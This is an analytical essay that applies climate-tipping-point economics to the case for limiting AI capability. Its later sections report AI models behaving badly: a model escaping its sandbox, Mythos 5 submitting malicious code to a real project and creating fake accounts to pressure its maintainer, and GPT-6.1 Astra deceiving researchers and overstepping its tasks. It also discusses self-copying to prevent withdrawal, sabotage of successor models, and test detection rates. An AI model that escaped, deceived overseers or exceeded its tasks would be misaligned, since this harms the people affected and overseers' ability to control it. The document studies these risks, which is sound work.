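Paid research speeds up learning only modestly in this model, cutting the time needed to halve the relative uncertainty about climate sensitivity from 51 years to 45. Natural variability accounts for nearly two-thirds of the noise in the measurements, so even perfect instruments would leave most of it. The best initial spending is about $340 billion a year, compared with roughly $450 million in 2005. That figure is less meaningful than it appears because it is close to a ceiling that depends on when Hwang and colleagues consider the planner to have learned enough. A stricter criterion raises the spending figure to $3.4 trillion, and a looser one lowers it to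 $34 billion.

Hwang and colleagues also acknowledge that they exaggerate the effect of learning by fixing a true climate sensitivity, to which the planner's estimate converges. The true value is 3°C in the main case, slightly below the planner's initial estimate, so learning tends to lower the estimate. They report that the general pattern held for other true values.

Learning may also lower the tax even when no one does research. In Wiskich's model, the planner cuts the tax after learning that the climate has not tipped.

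Information can be worth much more when there is a threshold. Hwang and colleagues cite an estimate by Keller and others that learning the climate sensitivity is worth about $10 billion, but $800 billion if warming must stay below 2.5°C. With a hard limit, a planner who learns too late can't correct the mistake. Research can therefore replace early abatement only if emissions can still fall fast enough after researchers find that the sensitivity is high.

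### Crossings that nobody notices

In most threshold models, the planner finds out immediately when the climate has tipped. But an ice sheet could pass the point of no return decades before anyone can tell.

A planner can have less reason to stop when it can't tell whether it has crossed the threshold. The planner in the stepping example at the start stops after four safe steps, because the chance of crossing on the fifth has risen to one in six. Suppose instead that the loss appears only long after the crossing. After four steps, the planner doesn't know whether they were safe, and there is a 40 percent chance that it has already crossed the threshold. The chance that the fifth step causes the crossing is then only one in ten. The expected loss from that step is 5, less than the gain of 8, and the same is true of every later step, so the planner never stops.

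That result assumes that going further after crossing the threshold does no more harm. If the damage grows with each extra step, or if an early retreat could limit it, hidden crossings are a reason for more caution.

Discounting also weakens restraint if the loss comes long after the crossing.

On the other hand, a delay between crossing the threshold and seeing symptoms makes a pause more informative. Suppose a step had a 10 percent chance of crossing the threshold, and a crossing has a 10 percent chance of becoming visible in each later year. After ten years without symptoms, the probability that the crossing has happened falls from 10 percent to 3.7 percent, and after twenty years to 1.3 percent. The planner can therefore learn by waiting, unlike in Lemoine and Traeger's model. This information is most useful if the planner can still respond to a crossing that has already begun.

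Real signals would be less clear than this. In *Climate risks, tipping points and emission reduction*, Tankov and De Angelis model a world in which nobody knows how much more carbon it can emit before tipping, and measurement errors obscure whether it has already tipped. The best policy in their model alternates between strong and weak periods, depending on how likely people think it is that the world has crossed the threshold.

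Tankov and De Angelis assume that people are reluctant to cut emissions before tipping and become averse to climate risks afterwards. That assumption builds a reactive policy into the model and leaves less room for precaution before tipping. The switch between these attitudes is still a plausible warning for real policy, given how experts disagree over the Atlantic measurements.

### Disliking unknown probabilities

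Economists use "risk" for a danger whose probabilities are known and "ambiguity" for one whose probabilities are unknown. An ambiguity-averse person would rather face a 3 percent hazard than one equally likely to be 1 or 5 percent, although the average is the same.

Nobody knows the probability distribution for climate thresholds, but aversion to this ambiguity adds little to the optimal carbon tax in Lemoine and Traeger's work. In their working paper, even extreme ambiguity aversion raises the optimal tax in 2015 by only 6 percent, and they confirmed in their later article on ambiguous tipping points that the increase is small. Jensen and Traeger (2022), in *Pricing an Unknown Climate*, also found a very small effect when the ambiguity concerned climate sensitivity and the planner could learn about it. They showed that the effect can even change sign, depending on how uncertainty about the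 climate translates into uncertainty about welfare.

A rough calculation with the 1 and 5 percent hazards shows why ambiguity aversion may have a limited effect on the tax. Suppose the tax is $14, of which $4 is due to the threshold. If the planner acts as though the hazard were certainly 5 percent instead of 3, the $4 grows to about $6.70, and the total tax rises by 19 percent, to about $16.70. A planner with a milder dislike of ambiguity would choose a tax between these two totals. Only a much more pessimistic prior or a much larger threshold component could raise the tax a lot.

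Chang tested four definitions of ambiguity aversion, and all of them gave the planner a reason to abate more. Some of the added restraint came before any tipping point, because the planner slowed down ahead of temperatures at which the most pessimistic available prior would start to dominate the decision.

KeAi's *Multiple climate ambiguities and optimal carbon emission abatement decisions* (2025), a publisher's summary of a study by Peixin Liu and others, reports that aversion to ambiguity about climate sensitivity or damage increases abatement, while aversion to ambiguity about the cost of abatement reduces it. A planner who distrusts the cost estimates cuts emissions less in case the cuts turn out to be expensive.

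Barnett, Brock and colleagues, in *Uncertainty, Social Valuation, and Climate Change Policy*, give uncertainty a larger role. Their planner doubts the models of productivity, climate, damage and new technology, and allows for errors they might all share. To choose a policy, the planner shifts probability towards bad outcomes, with a penalty for moving too far from the original estimates.

The model contains two possible surprises. One reveals how harmful high temperatures would be and becomes more likely as the planet warms. The other is the discovery of a completely clean technology, which becomes more likely as the planner invests in research. Barnett and colleagues found that the best policy includes substantial action from the start and becomes stronger in some respects after the first surprise.

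More uncertainty about whether research will succeed can lead the planner to invest more in it. Success would end emissions and remove a major source of uncertainty, which matters more to a planner who is more averse to uncertainty. But that aversion also makes research that might fail less attractive. When aversion is extreme, the second effect outweighs the first and the incentive to invest weakens.

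These findings don't contradict Lemoine and Traeger's estimate that ambiguity about a single threshold adds 6 percent to a carbon tax. Barnett and colleagues allow doubts about almost everything and include research as a second way to respond. "Substantial early action" also describes their whole policy, much of which the planner might choose without any aversion to ambiguity. Barnett and colleagues present their numbers to illustrate mechanisms, so Lemoine and Traeger's estimate remains the better guide to the effect on a carbon tax when only the threshold is ambiguous.

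### What a strong early hedge needs

For a planner who expects no further information, the amount worth spending to avoid the next stretch of warming is roughly

p × q × L × D

where p is the chance that the threshold lies in that stretch, q is the share of the risk that policy can remove, L is the loss from crossing and D is the discount for any delay before the loss arrives. Suppose p is 5 percent, q is 80 percent, the loss is worth 3.2 years of output and there is no delay. The planner should then be willing to spend up to 12.8 percent of one year's output.

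| Change | Worth spending, as a share of one year's output |
|---|---|
| None | 12.8% |
| Prior three times as wide, so p is 1.7% | 4.3% |
| Policy removes only 20% of the risk | 3.2% |
| Loss arrives 50 years later, discounted at 2% a year | 4.8% |
| All three changes together | 0.4% |

Each change alone leaves a hedge worth a few percent of output, but together they reduce it to almost nothing. A strong hedge is therefore justified only when there is a real chance that the threshold is close, policy can substantially reduce the danger, and the loss is large enough to matter after discounting.

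If better information is coming, early restraint is justified only if it also achieves something that later restraint can't. A planner who will learn the threshold in ten years, and won't reach dangerous temperatures for thirty, can postpone most of the cost. But if the warming already under way would reach dangerous temperatures within fifteen years, and emissions take twenty years to bring down, the planner has to start before learning the threshold.

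## Whether AI has dangerous capability levels of this kind

In November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they want AI companies to agree on these limits and to put safeguards in place before each step up. A defence of such limits that borrows from climate economics needs six premises:

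1. Some level of AI capability makes an irreversible catastrophe likely.
2. Nobody knows where that level is, and there is a real chance that it lies within the next few steps of development.
3. Developers can't undo the crossing.
4. If development slows, useful evidence arrives before the crossing.
5. Delay costs less than the risk it removes.
6. Restraint holds across all developers.

Restraint could be justified even if no useful evidence is coming, as in the stepping example, where the planner stopped because of the hazard alone. But the argument fails unless the danger exists, may be close and would be permanent.

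### One dangerous level, or risk at every step

Climate thresholds arise from mechanisms such as the salt feedback in the Atlantic circulation. AI research may have a similar feedback, because capable models speed up the work that produces more capable models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold for this feedback, which the company will treat as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation plausibly doubles the pace of progress. If more computing power and better algorithms together normally bring a ninefold gain in a year, doubling the pace would fit two years of progress into one, for an 81-fold gain.

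Faster progress is not itself a catastrophe, and the danger could grow without any sharp boundary. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models the catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control, with a hazard that rises gradually as models become more capable.

A planner may not be able to tell from experience whether catastrophe lies at a fixed threshold or each step in capability carries its own risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the next ten steps carry a 20 percent risk of catastrophe in total. That could reflect a 20 percent chance that a fixed threshold lies somewhere along them, or a separate 2.2 percent chance of catastrophe at each step.

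| | Fixed threshold | Risk at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Risk over all ten steps | 20% | 20% |
| Risk still ahead after five safe steps | 11% | 11% |
| Risk if research first reveals exactly where any threshold lies | 0 | 20% |

A developer who locates a threshold can stop just short of it and give up only the steps beyond it. If every step is risky, there is no threshold to find, and developers can reduce the danger only by stopping earlier or protecting themselves better. Restraint may be worthwhile either way, but slowing down to find a threshold makes sense only if one exists.

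### Several dangers at once

AI could also have more than one threshold. A model may be good at hacking but poor at biology, so the level at which it becomes dangerous for cyberattacks may differ from the level at which it helps people make biological weapons or escapes human control.

The more thresholds there are, the closer the nearest one is likely to be. If a single threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next ten steps, the chance that it lies in the next step is 10 percent. With three such independent thresholds, the chance that at least one lies in the next step is 27 percent, and the average distance to the nearest falls from 5 steps to 2.5.

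On the other hand, AI developers can address each danger separately. OpenAI restricted the strongest cyber functions of its Astra model, though Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company admitted this would also block some legitimate security work. Climate planners are less able to do this, because the same warming threatens ice sheets, forests and ocean currents. The advantage would shrink if AI began to automate AI research, which Anthropic expects could by itself make all the other threats develop very quickly.

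Cyberattacks and biological weapons also fit the idea of a threshold less well than loss of control does. A model that can help build a weapon does no harm of this kind until someone uses it for that, so the risk depends on how many people have access and for how long, which makes it closer to a state hazard. Losing control of a system that could resist correction would be more like the collapse of an ocean current, because the loss might sustain itself.

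### The case that no such level exists

Some researchers expect countermeasures to keep up with AI at every capability level. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the arguments that guests made on Lex Fridman's podcast. Of 209 conclusions about existential risk, 87 were optimistic and 106 pessimistic.

The AI researcher Yann LeCun is optimistic because he thinks developers build AI gradually and can correct it as they go. He argues that anyone targeted by an AI built to manipulate people will have an AI assistant at least as smart, which will block the attack as a spam filter blocks spam. He also argues that past breakthroughs have always led to countermeasures, and that new methods spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting, decisive lead. If he is right, a capability that would be catastrophic today may be harmless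 by the time it arrives.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy replies, in effect, that the defence has to work every time. He thinks permanently controlling a superintelligent system would require the most complex software ever written to run without a bug for a century or more, with no second chance after a failure. Koçak and colleagues found that the two agree about the current state of the technology and how bad extinction would be, but disagree about how fast capability will arrive and whether people can recover from failures.

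LeCun's argument is strongest for dangers that come as many separate attacks, because defenders can lose to some and learn from them. It is weaker for a pathogen, since vaccines take months to make and distribute however good the defenders' AI is. It also holds only if the first serious loss of control is survivable.

One episode from 2026 fits his view. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that OpenAI paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it. The company tightened its controls and resumed part of the work. This is some evidence that developers can recover from a breach at the present level of capability. It is much weaker evidence that they could recover from a breach by a system better than they are at security. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*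 (2026) predicts that AI models will soon do most security work, including defending against other models, which would leave the defenders dependent on the systems they are trying to control.

Premise 1 is therefore doubtful if it means one sharp level. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that the chance of permanent loss rises steeply over some range of capability unless protection also improves.

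### A threshold that can move

The level at which AI becomes dangerous depends partly on what developers do to make it safe, so protection needs to keep up as capabilities grow. This is a basic difference from climate, where physics mostly determines how much warming an ice sheet can survive, though the speed of warming may matter too.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the unprotected hazard is 0.25 percent a month today and doubles with each step in capability. If society will accept up to 1 percent a month, developers reach the limit after two steps. They reach it after four if safety research halves the hazard once every two steps, and never if the research halves the hazard at every step.

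Gan works out a more detailed scenario, in which the most advanced model would pose about 57 times the permitted hazard without protection, so safety research has to halve its hazard nearly six times. This would take at least 17 months at the assumed rate of progress, even if the lab devoted all its computing power to safety. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as assumed, no policy can reduce the hazard enough within 30 months. Nobody has measured that productivity, so it is unknown how quickly the threshold can move.

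A pause in AI development can therefore be useful even if developers learn nothing about where the threshold is, because safeguards built during the pause may raise it. In Lemoine and Traeger's climate model, by contrast, a pause does not move the threshold.

The threshold can also move closer. In the proposal *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), expects the main current methods of checking a model's alignment to become less reliable as models improve, and models to become more aware of being tested. A model can also become more dangerous after its release if people build better tools for it. So a developer who stops advancing can't count on staying safe, unlike the planner in Tsur and Zemel's model.

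OpenAI's handling of Astra illustrates how safeguards might move the threshold. On August 7, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's highest level of cyber risk. Later that month, it reported a two-week pause in part of its training. It also kept its largest planned run on hold and required monitoring whenever Astra used tools. On September 1, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the highest risk level. Two days later, it released Astra with stronger protections, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

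If those protections work, they moved the point at which Astra becomes dangerous. But the release is direct evidence only that OpenAI judged the protections good enough, and a company could reach the same judgment by relaxing its standards.

### What the companies' thresholds measure

OpenAI and Anthropic publish frameworks with capability thresholds. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets out two levels, High and Critical, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lists what each requires. Anthropic's policy has a separate threshold for each of several dangers.

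| Threshold | What the model can do | The company's response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Amplify existing routes to severe harm | Safeguards before deployment |
| OpenAI, Critical | Open up unprecedented routes to severe harm | Safeguards during development as well |
| Anthropic, known chemical or biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training make and use them | Filters on use, access controls, security |
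| Anthropic, novel chemical or biological weapons | Replace the scarce experts that a well-funded team would need | Protections at least as strong, covering more uses |
| Anthropic, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings | Plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely | Regular public reports on capabilities, monitoring and risk |
| Anthropic, automated research | Replace its research staff, or double the pace of progress | Stronger security, logging of all critical AI development, outside review |

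These definitions describe what a model can do. For cyberattacks, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. Whether a catastrophe follows depends on who uses the model, what its safeguards block and how well the targets defend themselves.

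A useful trigger also has to come before the harm. The companies' thresholds are the points at which they plan to add protection. We can't tell from them how much further a developer could go before a catastrophe, so it would be a mistake to treat Astra's Critical rating as a measurement of how close a catastrophe is.

It's also unclear when a model has crossed one of these lines. When Anthropic (2026) explained why it rewrote its policy, it acknowledged that preset levels had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that they pose little risk, but passing those tests doesn't establish that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

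In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate protection in place before the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The current version doesn't fix in advance which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. In its stricter recommendations for the whole industry, Anthropic asks developers to make a strong argument that their systems are safe.

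In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI's framework covers only specific dangers that the company can name and measure, so a danger that nobody has thought of has no threshold. Pachocki expects the next models to bring major new capabilities but writes, "I don’t know what those capabilities will be". He adds that OpenAI may not be testing for them.

### How far one step goes

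If the threshold's position is unknown, the chance that the next advance in AI capabilities will cross it depends on the size of that advance. Some of the advances in 2026 were large.

In April, Anthropic restricted its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organizations because of a jump in its hacking ability, and asked them to use it to secure their software. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. In June, Anthropic released a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

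Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments, rose even faster. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced the test in *ARC-AGI-3* in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1 percent. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 79 percent, as Mowshowitz reported in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

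A test score can jump without an equal jump in the underlying skill. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and fails if any one goes wrong. A model that gets each step right 80 percent of the time completes the task about 1 percent of the time. At 98 percent per step, it succeeds about 67 percent of the time. Some of the rise on ARC-AGI-3 may have happened this way. This possibility isn't very reassuring, because a serious cyberattack is also a long chain of steps, and steady improvement in each could suddenly make the whole attack feasible.

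Progress on a smoother measure has accelerated too. OpenAI has published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. Log-perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and lower is better. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that it fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast.

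If a threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next 0.3 of log-perplexity, six months of progress at the old pace covers 0.011 and has about a 3.7 percent chance of crossing it. At the new pace, six months covers 0.078 and the chance is about 26 percent. A developer that reviews its plans twice a year therefore takes a much larger risk between reviews, although, as with warming, speed alone doesn't change the total risk incurred in reaching a given level.

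The range of 0.3 is invented, and models that improve seven times faster at predicting code don't necessarily become more dangerous at the same rate. But Pachocki does give a specific range, from 0.70 down to 0.68, where he expects further transformative capabilities. An improvement of that size would have taken about 11 months at the old pace and would take under seven weeks at the new one.

The measure also lacks a common unit. Pachocki suggests using it, along with others, to set limits for all developers. But Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models divide text into more pieces per word than OpenAI's do, which makes Anthropic's scores look better. Climate scientists who disagree about a temperature threshold can still state it in the same unit.

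### Where the probabilities come from

Lontzek and colleagues based the hazard in their DSICE climate model on a survey of scientists. The answers were judgments, but they concerned particular physical systems that scientists can observe and simulate.

The prior over AI thresholds rests on much less evidence. Gan takes the numbers from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The example gives a 75 percent chance of catastrophe if development continues at full speed from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at virtually everything. The group expects that period to last 18 months. Gan presents the figures as the group's judgments and doesn't claim to have estimated them from data.

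If the risk is spread evenly over ten steps in capability, someone who puts the total at 75 percent should expect about 13 percent per step, and someone who puts it at 5 percent should expect about 0.5 percent. The hedge formula from the climate models multiplies the probability per step by the size of the loss, so, all else equal, the first person should be willing to spend about 25 times as much as the second on avoiding the next step.

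An AI forecaster also has to predict how people will respond, because the chance that a given level of AI leads to catastrophe depends on the safeguards in place when AI reaches that level. Two forecasters can agree about the technology and still give very different probabilities because one expects better safeguards. A climate scientist, by contrast, can estimate the chance that an ice sheet collapses at 3°C of warming without guessing how hard governments will try to prevent that warming.

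The evidence from 2026 supports part of premise 2. Nobody knows where a dangerous level lies, steps have become larger, and at least one developer expects important capabilities that it can't yet name, so it is hard to dismiss the next few steps as safe. But we can't derive a probability of catastrophe from this evidence or from ignorance alone. In the climate models, a very wide prior for the threshold lowered the estimated danger of the next stretch of warming. Someone who wants a strong hedge against AI therefore still needs a reason to think the threshold is near.

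### What developers can withdraw

A company that runs an AI model on its own computers can switch it off, block some of its functions or limit who uses it. OpenAI, for example, restricted Astra's cyber tools. Koh and Sanguanmoo model a firm that can never scale a technology back, which is too pessimistic for this kind of deployment.

A company that switches off a model can't take back everything the model has already done. Users still know about the software flaws it found and have the instructions it wrote. Switching it off is still valuable if the harm grows with use and someone notices in time.

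Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model has a 5 percent chance of being dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe, and that monitoring would reveal four in five such cases early enough to withdraw the model. The chance of a permanent disaster is then 1 percent if the model can be withdrawn and 5 percent if it can't.

A developer can't withdraw a model after publishing its weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. Anyone can copy them, run the model without the developer's monitoring, and train away its restrictions. Theft has the same effect, so a developer can withdraw a hosted model only as long as its weights are secure. Anthropic cites a report by the research organization RAND that calls protection against the most capable attackers "currently not possible".

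Published methods are even harder to withdraw, because knowledge of them spreads. Once a developer has published its method, deleting its own model only delays the point at which someone builds another. Governments could restrict the computing power needed to use the method, and they would have more time to respond if it required a large data center than if it ran on a laptop.

The clearest case for premise 3 is that an uncontrolled system could prevent its own withdrawal, for example by copying itself to computers that its developer doesn't control. Detection again makes a large difference. Since its summer incident, OpenAI has aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring finds something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Before the incident, this kind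 of monitoring did not cover every run in which a model used tools.

A system can do lasting damage without escaping. Anthropic notes that irreversible sabotage would generally go unnoticed. Its policy gives the example of a model used inside an AI company that manipulates its successors' training and the evidence used to judge their safety. The company could still switch that model off, but the successors might already be damaged.

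## Whether waiting or advancing reveals the danger

The fourth premise in the case for limits is that evidence about stronger AI systems can arrive before anyone builds them. Otherwise, a slower pace gives researchers more time but doesn't help them find a threshold. Economists who study new technologies have reached opposite recommendations about AI because they assume the evidence comes from different places.

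### When evidence comes with time

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which every sector can keep an old technology or adopt a new one that improves faster. The new technology may be harmful. If it is, the harm starts at an unknown date in all the sectors that use it, and some of them can't switch back to the old one. The more capable the new technology is by then, the more damage it does.

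The planner learns by waiting. Let μ be the probability that a disaster is coming, and λ the yearly rate at which it would strike if so. As long as no disaster happens, the planner's estimate of μ falls at the rate

λ·μ·(1 − μ)

Adoption doesn't appear in this formula, so the planner learns as much when no sector uses the technology as when all of them do.

A sector should adopt a new technology once the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with it after a disaster. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, there is initially a 20 percent chance of a disaster, which would take 20 years to arrive on average. Half of the sectors using the new technology could not give it up, and the damage is one to five times what a sector produces with it. The old technology improves by 2 percent a year. The table comes from solving their adoption condition for two rates of improvement in the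 new technology.

| Years without a disaster | Chance that one is coming | Sectors that should have adopted, new technology improving 2.6% a year | Same, improving 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 0% | Under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |

Adoption starts slowly and then speeds up, taking about 40 years to reach every sector in one case and almost 60 in the other. After the first couple of decades, the technology that improves faster should spread more slowly, because it would do more damage in a disaster and because its benefits grow so quickly that a short delay hardly reduces their total value. The result reverses in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output.

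Part of the delay occurs simply because the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so waiting sacrifices almost nothing at first. If the slower-improving version started 22 percent better, the first sectors should adopt it within two years instead of after 18, although the last would still wait about 35 years.

A bigger problem for the fourth premise is that in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the new technology keeps improving even when nobody uses it, and the planner slows down its use but not its development. An AI company that followed this policy would keep building stronger models and release them slowly. That would help against misuse but not against a system that causes a catastrophe inside the company. Acemoglu and Lensman also acknowledge that early adoption might teach people about misuse, which could be a reason to experiment in a few sectors.

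### When evidence comes from use

Harm may instead come to light only when people use the technology. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) models this case over two periods. In each, a planner chooses how much of the economy uses AI. Each unit of use brings a benefit and, if AI is harmful, damage that exceeds the benefit. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this equals the share of the economy using it in the first period, from zero with no adoption to certainty with full adoption.

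In an invented example, the benefit is 1, the damage is 4, and the planner values the second period at 90 percent of the first. Without learning, the planner adopts AI only if the chance of harm is below 25 percent.

Suppose the chance of harm is 35 percent and the planner can reverse adoption. Full adoption loses 0.4 on average in the first period, but the 65 percent chance that AI proves safe is worth 0.9 × 0.65, or about 0.59, in the second. The planner should therefore adopt AI even though it looks too dangerous on average, because a mistake lasts only one period.

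The next table applies Gans's model to three planners and shows how much of the economy should use AI in the first period. In the last column, researchers have a 50 percent chance of discovering any harm in a laboratory, no matter how little people use AI.

| Chance that AI is harmful | No learning | Learning through use, reversible | Learning through use, irreversible | Learning in a laboratory, irreversible |
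|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 69% | 0% |
| 28% | 0% | 100% | 42% | 0% |
| 35% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

When adoption is irreversible, learning about the danger by using the technology makes the optimistic planner more cautious and the mildly pessimistic one bolder. If laboratory tests can provide the evidence instead, all three planners wait, much as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model.

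Gans focuses mainly on job losses, misinformation and cybersecurity threats, and argues that researchers can find a technology's direct effects in a laboratory but not how people will respond to it. A new social media algorithm may look harmless in the short term and still change behaviour once many people use it. Regulators may learn very little about dangers like these from a long pause before release.

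Learning through use is much less attractive when the harm is a permanent catastrophe, because people may discover the danger only when the catastrophe happens. Use gives a warning only if smaller harms of the same kind come first.

### A speed limit that follows the evidence

AI developers learn about danger both by waiting and by advancing, and often know more than regulators about what they have found. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) studied a firm that learns only by advancing, under a regulator who doesn't know what the firm will discover or how quickly. They recommend a hard limit on development, with no extra tax on further development below that limit.

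Without a hard limit, the firm can fall into a pattern called weak optimism. Each step without a disaster makes the firm just hopeful enough to take the next one, even though a regulator with the same information would stop. A tax that rises in proportion to development doesn't reliably prevent this, and in the worst case society's loss has no upper bound.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo add learning by waiting. In their model, what the firm knows at a given technology level and date includes everything it could have learned at lower levels and earlier dates. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator, and it either bears less of the harm than society does or captures more of the gains.

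In each period, the regulator caps the technology at the level it would choose if it ran the technology itself, given its own information and what it might learn at the next level or in the next period. Good news raises the cap, but bad news can only freeze it, because the technology can't be scaled back.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other system of taxes, subsidies or caps gives society a better worst-case result than the limit, whatever the firm privately learns and however its interests differ from society's within the model. Roughly, this is because the firm is more eager to advance than society. If it stops below the limit, it has learned something that would make the regulator want to stop too, and if it wants to go too far, the limit prevents it.

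The other theorem is about regulators who can't commit to a policy in advance. Among rules with this guarantee, the speed limit is the only one the regulator would never have a reason to replace later, provided the technology has a finite number of levels. A reason to replace a rule means that another rule does at least as well in every case and better in some.

Neither theorem determines how low the limit should be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a technology at level L yields a benefit of L if it is safe and a loss of L² if it is harmful. Leaving aside anything learned later, a regulator who sees a 20 percent chance of harm should stop at level 2, and one who sees a 1 percent chance should stop at 49.5. The theorems support both limits equally. Such limits protect society against a firm with hidden knowledge or different interests, but not against a regulator whose estimate of the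 danger is badly wrong.

The argument for a speed limit doesn't rest only on information. In an extension of the model, a harmful technology can become safe while the firm waits, as people develop laws, vaccines or better safeguards. This is less likely at higher levels, where the harm is harder to reduce. Koh and Sanguanmoo find that a speed limit adjusted for this possibility has the same two properties.

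OpenAI's two-week training pause in the summer of 2026 had a similar purpose. It used the time to isolate its training systems better, expand monitoring and strengthen alignment training. OpenAI held back one large training run for longer than two weeks, then restarted it on August 28 under new safety and security requirements.

### What a clean test result is worth

To enforce a limit on capability, a regulator has to know how capable a model is. In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) rank capabilities by how dangerous they are and estimate a model's level from the most dangerous one that testers detect. This estimate is a lower bound because the model may have more dangerous capabilities that the tests missed.

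In the simplest version, testers detect dangerous capabilities at a constant rate r. If a model has gone s levels past a threshold, the chance that they miss the crossing is

e^(−r·s)

The table uses an r of 0.5 for weak tests and 2 for strong ones. These values match the results of an illustration by Bova and colleagues.

| Levels past the threshold | Chance that weak tests miss it | Chance that strong tests miss it |
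|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 78% | 37% |
| 1 | 61% | 14% |
| 2 | 37% | 2% |
| 5 | 8% | Under 0.01% |

These tests can detect a crossing only after it has happened, and they may detect it late. Gaps in testing add to the delay. In the illustration, if testers put little effort into capabilities more than one level past the threshold, the weak tests still have a 40 percent chance of missing the crossing when the model is five levels past it.

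Better tests, however, don't require a stronger model. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a new model is one level past the threshold. A clean result lowers that to 6.3 percent with the weak tests and to 1.5 percent with the strong ones. A developer that pauses to improve its tests can therefore learn a good deal about a model it has already built.

The calculation assumes that all dangers fall on a single scale, that tests give no false alarms, and that testers know which capability would be dangerous. A test may show that a model can break into well-protected computers, but even a perfect test wouldn't show how capable a system has to be before people can no longer control it.

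### What existing models revealed in 2026

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

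*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) describes the most serious case, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. This caused no real-world harm. On the morning of July 28, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving through the Tor anonymity network, and the team began reviewing the model's activity within minutes.

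Researchers at AISI then recreated the test in simulation to find out why the model had done this. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report that the model often concluded that its targets were part of the simulation, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The problem was especially prominent in Mythos 5, but they found similar results in other companies' models.

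OpenAI had a different kind of warning that autumn, from a model it had not yet released. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model was expected to be much better at working without human help. In internal tests, it tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on September 28 that it would not release the model because it "didn’t quite meet the bar" for safety.

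The decision is good evidence that a developer can learn something important between building a model and releasing it, but weaker evidence that slower development would have revealed the same thing, because OpenAI had to build GPT-6.1 Astra before it could observe the behaviour.

### Findings that needed a stronger model

Some discoveries in 2026 depended on a new model, while others required only that someone look more carefully at what already existed.

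| Finding | What it took |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Astra deceives researchers and oversteps its tasks | Building GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Mythos 5 attacks real people during a test | Building and running Mythos 5 |
| Astra has critical cyber capabilities | Building Astra, then more than three weeks |
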